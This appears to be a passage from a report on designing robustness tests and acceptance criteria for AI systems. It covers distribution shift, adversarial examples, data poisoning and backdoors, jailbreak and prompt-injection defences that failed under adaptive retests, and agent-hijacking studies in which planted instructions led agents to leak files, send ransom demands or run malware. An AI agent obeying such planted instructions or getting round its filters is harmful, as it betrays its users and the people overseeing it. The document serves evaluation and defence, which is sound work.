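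Test data can shift even when the people collecting it try to reproduce the original conditions. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure used to build the ImageNet test set. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and had online workers check them under the original instructions. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, with the best model falling from 82.9% to 72.2%.

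Chance explains at most about one point of this drop. Recht and colleagues also think it unlikely that developers had tuned their models to the old photographs, since the models kept almost the same ranking and the newer models lost less. The new photographs were apparently just a bit harder. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate photographs, the models regained their old scores almost exactly.

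This matters when a testing body replaces its test set, for instance because questions have leaked. With a pass mark of 80%, the best model would have passed the old test and failed the new one. The body could run a range of reference models on both sets and adjust the mark. Recht and colleagues found that new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so an old mark of 80% corresponds to a new mark of about 69%.

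WILDS contains shifts that arise in real applications. Koh and colleagues compared each result under a shift with a result without it. Five of the ten comparisons appear below.

| Task | What differs in the test | Score without the shift | Score with it | Same test population in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue images | Another hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | No |
| Find wheat heads in field photographs | Other countries | 63.3 | 49.6 | Yes |
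| Classify land use from satellite images | Later years; worst region counts | 48.6 | 32.3 | Yes |
| Detect toxic comments | Worst group counts instead of the average | 92.2 | 56.0 | No |
| Complete program code | Other software projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | No |

The last column matters because a score can fall for reasons other than shift. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to find even for a model trained there. To isolate the effect of shift, Koh and colleagues trained a second wheat model partly on data from the test countries and tested both models there. They didn't do this for the tumour task, so harder images at the new hospital could explain some of the drop of nearly 23 points.

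The tumour result is also less precise than one would expect from 455,954 images, because they come from only five hospitals. The test covers one new hospital, so the drop in score there is weak evidence of how a model would perform at a sixth. Training the same kind of model again also changed the score at the new hospital by several points. A developer could train many models and submit the one that happened to score best there, which is a good reason to keep the test hospital secret.

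The ten datasets also don't show how often shift does harm, because Koh and colleagues chose them for their large drops in performance. They left out real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including one in which driving software had to recognise objects in different locations.

Accuracy on ordinary data sometimes predicts accuracy under shift, which can reduce the testing needed. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that the two were strongly correlated across many kinds of model, on photographs, satellite images and pictures of wildlife. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for tumour images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that it can become negative when the training data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features, so a model that does better on ordinary data may do worse under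 shift. A tester can therefore rely on the correlation only for a shift where someone has already measured it, which rules out cases such as a hospital with an unfamiliar scanner.

### How quickly a system can fail as the shift grows

A test at one severity of shift can miss a collapse in performance at a slightly higher severity. An experiment in Robey's thesis, first published in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022), used small networks that read handwritten digits. The researchers trained a second network to generate changed versions of a digit, such as slanted ones. A number δ limits how far these versions may depart from the original. For each digit, a verification program tried to prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every version within that limit, whereas a test would check only the versions it tries.

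They took 100 digits that the classifier read correctly and counted the proofs:

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Size | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Slant (shear) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |

For slanted digits, doubling the limit reduced the count from 76 to 4. A developer who reported only the first column could claim fair robustness to slant, and a buyer wouldn't know how close the sharp drop was. For changes in size, the drop comes somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5, so testing at the same two levels would have missed it.

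The program had 20 minutes for each digit and sometimes gave no answer, so the 96 digits without a proof at δ = 0.2 aren't necessarily misread. δ limits a setting inside the generating network, not an angle, and the same value can allow more slant for one digit than for another. A standard would need a quantity that people can measure, such as degrees of slant or metres of visibility. It should then require results at several levels, up to the edge of the operating conditions and preferably a little beyond.

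In another part of the experiment, two classifiers trained in different ways both correctly classified about 79% of generated slanted digits. The program could prove robustness at δ = 0.1 for 74% of digits with one classifier but only 37% with the other. An average over random slants does not show this difference.

### Shift in language models and agents

What counts as a shift is often unclear for a language model. The training data cover much of the web, and developers seldom publish them, so an outside tester can't tell whether a request is new to the model. The tester can more easily compare the conditions of use with those of earlier tests. Under that comparison, rewording an agent's instructions, as Rabanser and colleagues did, is a covariate shift, because the inputs change but the right answers don't.

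Concept shift may be the more common problem in offices. Suppose an airline changes its refund rules on 1 March. The same customer question now has a different correct answer than it had in February, and an agent that learned the old rules or finds an outdated page will give a fluent wrong answer. Agents also partly create their own inputs. An agent that clicks the wrong link on a redesigned website reaches pages that testers didn't think to include, and each step after that can take it further from the tested conditions.

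A tester can make each of these changes a separate test condition. The airline could run the same tasks with the original set-up, reworded requests, new refund rules and a redesigned booking page, and report a success rate for each. It should also test some of the changes together, since an agent that handles each one alone may fail when a new rule appears on a new page.

### Four possible criteria

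Four kinds of acceptance criterion are available for shift. The limits in the table are invented.

| Criterion | Example for the recogniser | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute floor | At least 90% of all signs right | Poor results in a small group |
| Permitted drop | At most 5 points worse at night than by day | A system that is equally bad at both times |
| Worst group | At least 90% right in every listed group | Groups that nobody listed |
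| Detection and safe fallback | The display goes blank when the car can't read the sign reliably | Errors that look normal to the system |

A fixed minimum performance score is closest to what users care about, but whether a system meets it depends on the mixture of test cases and, as with the repeated ImageNet test, on how hard those cases happen to be.

Limiting how far the score may drop partly corrects for difficulty, but it can favour the worse product. AlexNet was slightly more robust than ResNet-50 when measured by the increase in errors, but it still made more errors in conditions such as snow. A developer could even meet the limit by making the recogniser less accurate by day, without improving it at night. The drop is more useful for diagnosis. If the score falls but a model trained on the new conditions does no better, the task is harder there, and more data from those conditions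 probably won't help.

A worst-group limit would have revealed the toxic-comment model's weakness. Its overall accuracy was 92.2%, but Koh and colleagues also calculated its accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments that mention groups such as Christians or women, and the lowest result was 56.0%. A training method that concentrates on the worst group raised this to 70.0%, so measuring the problem also helped to reduce it. But this required comments labeled by the groups they mention, and the problem would have gone unnoticed in any group without a label.

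With detection and fallback, the system doesn't have to work everywhere as long as it detects when it can't. The recogniser is wrong about 30% of signs at night. Suppose it blanks the display for 80% of those signs and for 20% of the signs it would have got right. Drivers then see the correct limit at 56% of signs, a wrong one at 6% and a blank at 38%. Of the limits displayed, 90% are correct, so the recogniser would narrowly pass a floor that ignored blanks. A standard has to limit wrong displays and blanks separately, and it has to test what happens after a blank. A driver can look at the road, but a self-driving car needs another source for the speed limit. Detection also doesn't help with the British signs, because the pictures don't look unusual.

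A standard could require a minimum performance for every listed group inside the operating conditions, and require the system to detect when it leaves those conditions. This would cover more than any single criterion. The first recogniser would fail at night. Its maker could then improve it or, if the standard allows it, exclude night driving and show that the display reliably goes blank after dark.

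### Monitoring after release

Tests before release don't cover conditions that don't exist yet, such as redesigned signs, new hospital scanners or changed airline rules. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues, 2026) reviews how transport companies run machine-learning systems. It treats continuous monitoring as a basic requirement and describes automated retraining as a response to changing data. Each retrained model then needs its own test.

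Some monitoring needs no labels. For example, a car can record what share of the signs it passes are in the dark. If the tester measured 95% accuracy by day and 70% at night, the maker can weight those rates by the recorded shares to calculate the expected score. It falls below the pass mark of 90% once more than a fifth of signs are at night. This works only as long as the day and night rates stay the same.

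Checking the rates usually requires correct labels, which are expensive or arrive late. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes predicting accuracy under shift from how often different models agree, which an operator can measure without labels. This could serve as an early warning, but it can't replace labels, because models trained on the same German signs can all give the same wrong answer for a British sign.

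To catch that kind of failure, someone has to check a sample by hand. Suppose a recogniser normally misreads 1% of signs, and the car maker checks 300 randomly chosen signs a month and investigates if it finds eight or more failures. The chance of a false alarm is then about 1% each month. If the failure rate rises to 3%, the maker has about a two-thirds chance of noticing within one month and a 90% chance within two. Until it notices, cars will misread signs at three times the permitted rate. That may be tolerable for a speed display, but for the X-ray program it could mean that patients go home without treatment.

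A monitoring requirement therefore has to be as precise as the test itself. It has to state what the operator measures, on how many cases and how often, and which value triggers action. It also has to name the action, such as restricting the system to daylight or switching it off, and the person with the authority to order it. Otherwise the operator could record a rising failure rate for months without having to act.

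## How a test against deliberate attack is designed

An attacker looks for a system's weak points, whereas fog or a new hospital scanner causes failures by accident. A test against attack therefore has to include a search for inputs that make the system fail. The hardest part is interpreting a search that finds none, because the tester may have searched badly.

### A worst case instead of an average

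Suppose a recogniser is tested on 1,000 road signs, each with 10,000 places where somebody could put a small sticker (all figures are invented). On 300 of the signs, a sticker in exactly one place causes a misreading, and the other 700 are safe wherever the sticker goes. A tester who puts one sticker at a random place on each sign has a 97% chance of seeing no failure. If none occurs, the tester could truthfully report, by the rule of three, that random stickers cause a failure in fewer than 0.3% of cases. An attacker who can try every place would still fool the recogniser on 30% of the signs.

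The attacker's chances depend on the system's robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that it gets right under every permitted change:

robust accuracy = *P*( *f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ in *S*(*x*) ), with (*x*, *y*) drawn from the population.

Here *f* is the system, *x* an input, *y* its correct label, and *S*(*x*) the set of versions of *x* that the attacker may produce, including *x* itself. The tester still draws the signs at random, but for each one has to search *S*(*x*) for a version that the system gets wrong. In the example, accuracy is 99.997% with random stickers and robust accuracy is 70%.

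A shift test takes the worst case over distributions, so one set of conditions, such as night, applies to all signs at once. In a test against deliberate attack, the attacker can choose a different place for each sign. If he had to use the same place on every sign, and the best one worked on 50 of the 1,000 signs, he would fool the recogniser on only 5% of them. A standard therefore has to specify whether the attacker may tailor the attack to each input.

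### What the threat model has to state

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks (AI 100-2), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It doesn't classify them by effort, but a test has to specify effort because somebody must decide when to stop searching for an attack. The table applies the five parts of a threat model to two systems from earlier sections, with invented details.

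| Part | Stickers against the recogniser | A planted sentence against the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The display shows a wrong speed limit or none | The assistant sends a confidential file to an outsider |
| Knowledge | The model's design and parameters | The product's documentation, including its defences |
| Access | A car of the same model, and signs on public roads | A shared folder that the assistant reads, and an account for trying things out |
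| Permitted actions | Stickers on up to 10% of a sign's surface | Any text of up to one page |
| Effort | 20 working days | Five people for two weeks, with up to 100,000 queries |

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by their goal, which can be to stop or slow down a system (availability), make it give wrong results (integrity) or extract information (privacy). For systems that generate text or pictures, they add misuse, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on output. The goal also determines which wrong answers count as a successful attack. Making the recogniser read a 50 as a 120 is harder than making it read anything other than 50, so the success rate will be lower if the test counts only readings of 120.

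White-box tests assume an attacker who knows the whole system. They are relevant even to commercial products whose details are secret, because secrecy gives them only limited protection. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also develop an attack on a similar model and transfer it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested an automated attack against MELON, a defence against prompt injection. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with it.

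**Access.** An attacker may be able to query the system, change its inputs, change documents or web pages it will read, or tamper with its training data, parameters or code. An attacker who plants a sentence in a shared folder doesn't need to talk to the victim's assistant, so a test that only tries hostile requests from the user would miss this attack.

**Permitted actions.** Researchers on image classifiers have mostly studied changes too small for people to notice. Gilmer and colleagues criticised this in 2018 because they couldn't find a convincing real case in which an attacker had to keep to such changes. Vassilev and colleagues have since collected cases that support the criticism. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. In another case, researchers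 examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had classified with low confidence. They found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping and blurring.

Tests that limit an attacker to tiny changes to the input are still useful in research, because a computer can check exactly whether an attack stayed within the limit. A failure is informative because a real attacker can usually do more, but a buyer learns little from a pass about how the system handles masks or stickers. A standard for a product should therefore base the attacker's permitted actions on what people could do to that product, even if those actions are harder to define.

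The result of a test can depend on how much effort the tester puts into the attack. One automated method that Nasr and colleagues cite makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to optimise a single short piece of text. A tester who stops after 1,000 queries may find nothing simply because they stopped too soon. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours. Such an attacker may be unrealistic for a speed display. If testers reported the attack's success at several levels of effort, a car maker and a bank could each look up the level that concerns them.

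### Attacks on training data and components

The attacks in the table happen after the developer has finished the model. An attacker who contaminates the training data acts earlier, so the test has to include training. Suppose 50 hospitals contribute images to the X-ray program and, under the threat model, an attacker can control one of them. The tester tampers with that hospital's images in a copy of the data, trains the program again on that copy and compares the result with the original. This tests the whole training procedure, including any checks that remove suspicious images.

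The threat model for a data-poisoning test has to state how much of the training data the attacker controls and whether he can change the labels. Often he can't change them. For example, a company may collect suspicious files from the public but label them with its own antivirus software. Attackers can also tamper with data collected from the web. Publishers of large training sets often supply a list of web addresses instead of the content, so an attacker can buy some of the expired addresses and put new content there.

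Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary accuracy tests usually detect poisoning that degrades the whole model. Those tests can miss targeted poisoning, which changes the answers for only a few inputs, and backdoors, which stay inactive until a particular trigger appears, such as a small patch in a picture. A hospital could run a backdoored program on thousands of X-rays and measure a very low failure rate because none of the images contained the trigger.

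Testing a purchased model is even harder, because the buyer usually can't retrain it from scratch. Some methods can find triggers in a finished model, but many assume that the trigger always looks the same. Backdoors can also survive further training by the buyer and training meant to make the model safer. Vassilev and colleagues report that backdoors can't be distinguished from natural features of the data without extra assumptions about the attack.

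A standard shouldn't accept "no backdoor found" as proof that there is none. It can require evidence of where the model and data came from, with cryptographic checks that nobody has altered them since. NSCAI's final report recommended this, as Vassilev and colleagues point out. Such records can't rule out a dishonest supplier, but they narrow down who could have tampered with the model or data.

The NIST taxonomy also leaves out conventional attacks on the computers and software around a model. A standard based only on the taxonomy would not cover an intruder who steals a password and replaces the model file.

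### Why a failed attack proves so little

An attack can only find failures that exist, but it may overlook some. If a tester attacks 100 signs and fools the recogniser on 10, its robust accuracy on those signs is at most 90%. The true value could be much lower. In general,

robust accuracy ≤ share of inputs on which no attack has succeeded.

Each further attack can lower this upper bound but never raise it. If a second attack works on 15 signs, including five on which the first had already worked, the recogniser has failed on 20 of the 100 signs and the bound is 80%. Averaging the accuracies under the two attacks, 90% and 85%, would give 87.5%, which is too high because an attacker can choose whichever method works on a given sign.

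The gap between average and worst-case robustness can be large when the attacks are of different kinds. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points for leading image models, but this result comes from a single independent researcher and needs confirmation. Talluri also cites a study of 16 models under nine attacks at 20 strengths, in which worst-case robustness was below random guessing.

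Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

Testers can at least check whether their attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a faulty test:

- The attack doesn't succeed every time even when it may change the picture without limit.
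- Allowing much larger changes doesn't increase the success rate.
- An attack without access to the model's internals does better than one with full access.
- Random trials find failures that the directed search misses.

A standard could require all of these checks, but they only detect a badly run search. A test that passes them can still miss a better-designed attack.

### What happened when outsiders tried again

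Defences have often performed much worse under a better test than under their first one. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers that ICLR, a leading conference, had just accepted. All nine were presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, and none came with a mathematical proof.

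Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Automated attacks usually follow a gradient, which shows how to change a picture to increase the model's error. These defences made the gradient useless but left the failures in place. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of them completely and one partly, while staying within the limits on attacks that the defences' developers had set. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others.

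One of the two remaining defences was adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data with their correct labels. It was the strongest defence in the comparison, but it classified only 47% of the pictures correctly when an attacker could change every colour value by about 8 of 256 levels. An ordinary classifier gets about 95% of similar photographs right when nobody attacks it.

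Defences can fail even when their developers have tried adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues selected 13 defences from leading conferences and got around all of them, using only known tools and simpler attacks than the developers had tried. By then nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation, compared with about a third in 2018. The developers of 12 of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

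Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, not a random sample, so some published defences may still work. But their result shows that a developer's statement that adaptive attacks failed is weak evidence that a defence works, even after peer review.

The same pattern has appeared with language models. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to ignore its restrictions. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

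| What the defence does | Defences retested | Attack success in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Adds protective instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Filters inputs or outputs with a second model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
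| Uses a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% to 95% for MELON |

With a fixed set of known attacks, the success rate was as low as 1% against the first two defences in the table and 2% against MetaSecAlign. In the retest, these rates rose to more than 95%, so the original tests had mostly measured how well the defences handled familiar attacks.

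Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the 12 defences by these numbers, because the tests differed. They also allowed the attacker a lot of effort and, when testing filters, gave the search access to the detector's confidence score. Many real attackers have neither advantage. Filters can still stop unsophisticated attacks, so a company may have good reason to install one that experts can bypass, though it can't claim to be secure against experts.

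Rando and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that the problems in language-model research are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the older ones. When an attack alters a photograph, a computer can verify that the change was within the limit and that the model mislabeled the image. A jailbreak can be any text, and somebody has to judge whether the model's answer is harmful. Automated judges are unreliable because an attack can fool them too, so Nasr and colleagues checked all of their successful attacks by hand.

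### Proof as the lower bound

A mathematical proof can guarantee that the system keeps its answer under every change in a defined set, which attacks can't do. The share of inputs with both a correct answer and such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. If the system has correct, proven answers for 49% of a set of pictures and still answers 60% correctly under the best attack, its robust accuracy on that set is between 49% and 60%.

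Randomised smoothing is a way to get such proofs for large classifiers. It runs the classifier *f* on many copies of a picture *x*, each with random noise ε added to its colour values, and returns the most frequent answer:

*g*(*x*) = the class *c* with the highest *P*( *f*(*x* + ε) = *c* ), where ε ~ *N*(0, σ²*I*).

The number σ sets the strength of the noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for this method. In its simpler form, the answer can't change as long as the attacker's change is shorter than

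*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here *p* is the probability of the most frequent answer, which must be above one half, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The length of a change, known as its ℓ₂ norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values.

The guarantee works because noisy copies of two similar pictures largely overlap, so the classifier can't treat the two sets of copies very differently. In the worst case, a change of length *r* lowers *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ). The lowered value stays above one half exactly when *r* is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*).

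Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and 90% of noisy copies get the same answer. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius *R* is about 0.64. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, the proof covers a shift of only about 0.4 of one brightness level out of 255 in each value. If a sticker covers a tenth of the picture and changes the values there by half the full range, the proof doesn't cover it, because the change has a length of about 61, nearly 100 times the radius.

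Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for 49% of ImageNet photographs against changes shorter than 0.5. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that such methods typically guarantee radii smaller than changes people wouldn't notice. Other noise distributions can protect against other sets of changes, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes, but someone still has to define each set mathematically.

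Attackers can also make changes outside the set. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites a "Shadow Attack" against defences of this kind. The attack makes changes that are larger than the guaranteed radius but still look natural, so it doesn't disprove the mathematical guarantee.

The guarantee also depends on sampling, because testers can only estimate *p*. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, *p* is at least 99.7% by the rule of three, with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.37. The proof applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a car maker that publishes the guarantee must also run many noisy copies of every camera picture in the car, which may be too slow.

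Formal verification, which the slanted-digit experiment used, doesn't depend on random samples, but Vassilev and colleagues report that it scales poorly to large models. Verification programs can also have bugs; according to Talluri, a test suite exposed some in three established programs.

Some proofs cover tampering with the training data. The developer divides the data into separate groups, trains one model on each, and takes a vote among the models. Suppose 70 of 100 models read a sign as 50 and 20 read it as 80. Each picture an attacker adds goes into one group, so it can change only one vote. Even 24 added pictures would leave at least 46 votes for 50 and at most 44 for 80. But each model learns from only a hundredth of the data, which may make it less accurate.

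These proofs are of little help for language models because nobody has a usable definition of "all texts an attacker might write". Developers can sometimes prove something about the product around the model instead. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing applications to assume that prompt injection will succeed, for instance by separating permissions. If the office assistant can't send anything to outsiders while it is reading shared documents, no planted sentence can make it do so. A tester can check that restriction much as they would check conventional software. However, the restriction makes the assistant less useful, and a planted sentence could still make it write a misleading summary.

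### Fixed attack suites and expert teams

Where there is no proof of robustness, a standard has to rely on attacks, which it can specify more or less strictly. The simplest option is a fixed list of hostile inputs. It is easy to run and gives everyone the same test, but the inputs were developed against other systems, and a developer can train a model to resist them. It works best for checking that known weaknesses haven't returned after an update.

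A fixed attack program searches for new inputs on each system it tests. AutoAttack, a well-known example for image classifiers, combines four automated attacks with preset parameters. According to Talluri, its developers used it to re-evaluate more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than before in all but one, often by more than 10 points. Public rankings that use a fixed program let people compare models directly. But a later attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, so a model may rank high partly because the program lacks attacks that would work better against it.

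Expert teams can change their whole approach after studying a defence. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the participants together succeeded in every case, the automated search in 69%, and the fixed attacks in none. The comparison somewhat favours the humans because it counts a success by any participant. A company that hires five testers for two weeks is unlikely to get the same coverage.

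Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. AI agents may eventually change this. Talluri cites a 2025 study in which the best agent broke 75% of defences set as simplified exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. A stronger language model broke 21% of the defences in real research code. Agents have improved since, so a standard should permit them as testers but not assume they can replace people.

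Expert attacks are hard to reproduce. A standard can't fix the team's ideas, but it can fix the conditions under which the team works:

| | Fixed attack program | Expert team |
|---|---|---|
| What the standard can fix | Version, parameters, permitted changes, number of steps, checks for a faulty search | Goal, access, information about the defence, number of people, time, computing power, records |
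| What remains open | Whether a newer attack would succeed | Whether another team would find more |
| When to repeat the test | When a stronger version comes out | After a set period, a change to the system or a relevant new attack |

The test conditions should include independence from the developer. Developers have good reason to attack their own systems because they know them best, but they also have a reason to stop early. In the studies by Athalye, Tramèr and Nasr and their colleagues, outsiders found what the original evaluations had missed. ISO plans a document on red teaming that could settle some of these conditions.

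A standard could also require a check of the testing team's ability. The organiser would give the team a second version of the system with a hidden weakness of a known kind. If the team doesn't find that weakness, its failure to break the real system is little evidence that the system is secure. Even a team that finds it could miss a different weakness in the real system.

The two methods work best in sequence, with the fixed program first and the experts second. The program can reject weak systems with little effort, because one valid success within the threat model is conclusive, however simple the attack. Experts then spend their time on the systems that survive, and the standards body adds the experts' successful methods to the next version of the program. The team should also record its failed attempts so that the next team can see which ideas are untried.

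## When a system counts as resistant enough to attack

Skilled attackers can usually get past a system's defenses. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, so a standard that allowed no successful attacks would have failed all 13. But the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and an acceptance criterion has to allow some successes to distinguish them. It can limit how often attacks succeed or set a minimum effort for a successful attack.

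### One rate, two risks

The usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed, or of attackers' goals that are achieved. Suppose a tester sends each of 1,000 harmful requests once to two language models, and each model complies with ten, for an attack success rate of 1%. The first model has a 1% chance of complying with any request each time it is sent, while the second always complies with the same ten requests and never with the other 990.

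The tester now sends every request 100 times. The share of requests with which the first model complies at least once is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

For the second model, the share is still 1%.

| Tries per request | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

The two models need different repairs. The first developer could suspend accounts that keep repeating a refused request. That wouldn't help the second developer, because an attacker who wants one of the ten answers gets it on the first try. But the second developer can examine those ten requests and fix the model's responses to them.

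Most real systems probably lie somewhere between these extremes. If request *i* succeeds with probability *q*ᵢ on each try, and the tries are independent, the success rate after *k* tries is

the average over all requests of 1 − (1 − *q*ᵢ)ᵏ.

A test with one try per request estimates only *q̄*, the average of the *q*ᵢ. The rate after *k* tries can lie anywhere between *q̄* and 1 − (1 − *q̄*)ᵏ. If the single-try rate is 1%, the rate after 100 tries could be anywhere from 1% to 63%, and the tester has to repeat the attacks to narrow the range. An attacker who learns from each refusal, instead of sending the same text again, may do better than the upper figure.

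### The agent-hijacking study

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a study that included repeated attack attempts. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich in which an agent handles office work, travel, chat messages and banking. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task and encounters data containing an attacker's instructions for a malicious one. The agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the attack success rates don't describe current agents, but the problems with measuring those rates haven't changed.

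Attacks for five malicious tasks succeeded on average 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts. If every attempt in every scenario had had the same 57% chance of success, fewer than one scenario in a billion would have resisted all 25. About a fifth apparently did, so the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, a pattern that the single-attempt average did not show.

The five tasks also differed greatly in how much harm they would do. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to email the user's five largest files to an outsider, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. The institute found that stealing data succeeded less often than average, while getting the agent to download and run a malicious program succeeded often and could enable further attacks.

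The average depends on which goals are tested, just as it depends on the mix of day and night signs, so a standard has to fix the list of goals. It should also set a separate limit for each goal, or at least for each level of harm, because blocking a harmless email doesn't make up for allowing a ransom demand.

The choice of attack made the largest difference in the study. AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for this model using a random subset of the office tasks, and tested them on the rest. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, although they weren't designed for them.

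If the pass mark were 15%, the agent would have passed before this exercise and failed after it. A certificate that gives a success rate therefore has to name the attack and describe how much effort went into developing it.

### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together allow a fair comparison of attack success rates. First, the quantities behind the rates must be comparable, a condition the researchers call conceptual coherence. For example, a new drug's two-year survival rate cannot be fairly compared with an old drug's three-year rate. Second, each rate must validly measure the quantity it stands for.

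Published comparisons don't always meet the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison of two methods for getting Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat to answer harmful requests. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request, and the experimenters collected a single answer after 500 search steps. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. The experimenters collected eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring program picked the most promising one. The reported success rates were 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation.

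These rates count different things. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" is also misleading, because such studies usually report the share of goals reached, not the share of attempts that worked. Allowing more attempts per goal can raise the share of goals reached.

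To find out how much the settings themselves mattered, they repeated the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2. The success rate for a single answer stayed around 20% under nearly all settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 answers rose as the settings became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is enough for an attacker who can try many times. The more random settings therefore made the model behave more like the first invented model in the earlier example and less like the second.

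Repeating a request without a jailbreak can be a strong attack. An earlier study compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 tries per request, and the best reached a success rate of 88% on the 7B version of Llama 2. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with the model's output set to be very random, and got 83%. They used a different judge, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the other methods in the earlier study had scored below 60%. Before crediting a high success rate to a clever attack, a tester should check what repetition alone achieves.

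The second condition, validity, can fail because the requests aren't harmful. One of those 160 requests was for tips on using adult dating apps. The earlier study had reported a success rate above 80% for political requests, which it treated as forbidden by OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against those rules and found that one was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed, so a model that answers those two hasn't failed.

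**Who judges.** Researchers often let another program decide whether an answer counts as a success, and that program makes mistakes. If it recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the harmless answers, the expected success rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate. In an example from the paper, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge can still report 60% for one system and 46% for the other, if it errs towards alarm on the first and is more balanced on the second. Equal accuracy on both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

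The choice of judge has reversed which of two models appeared more resistant. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that a rule-based judge scored as succeeding 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT put the rates at 64% and 36%.

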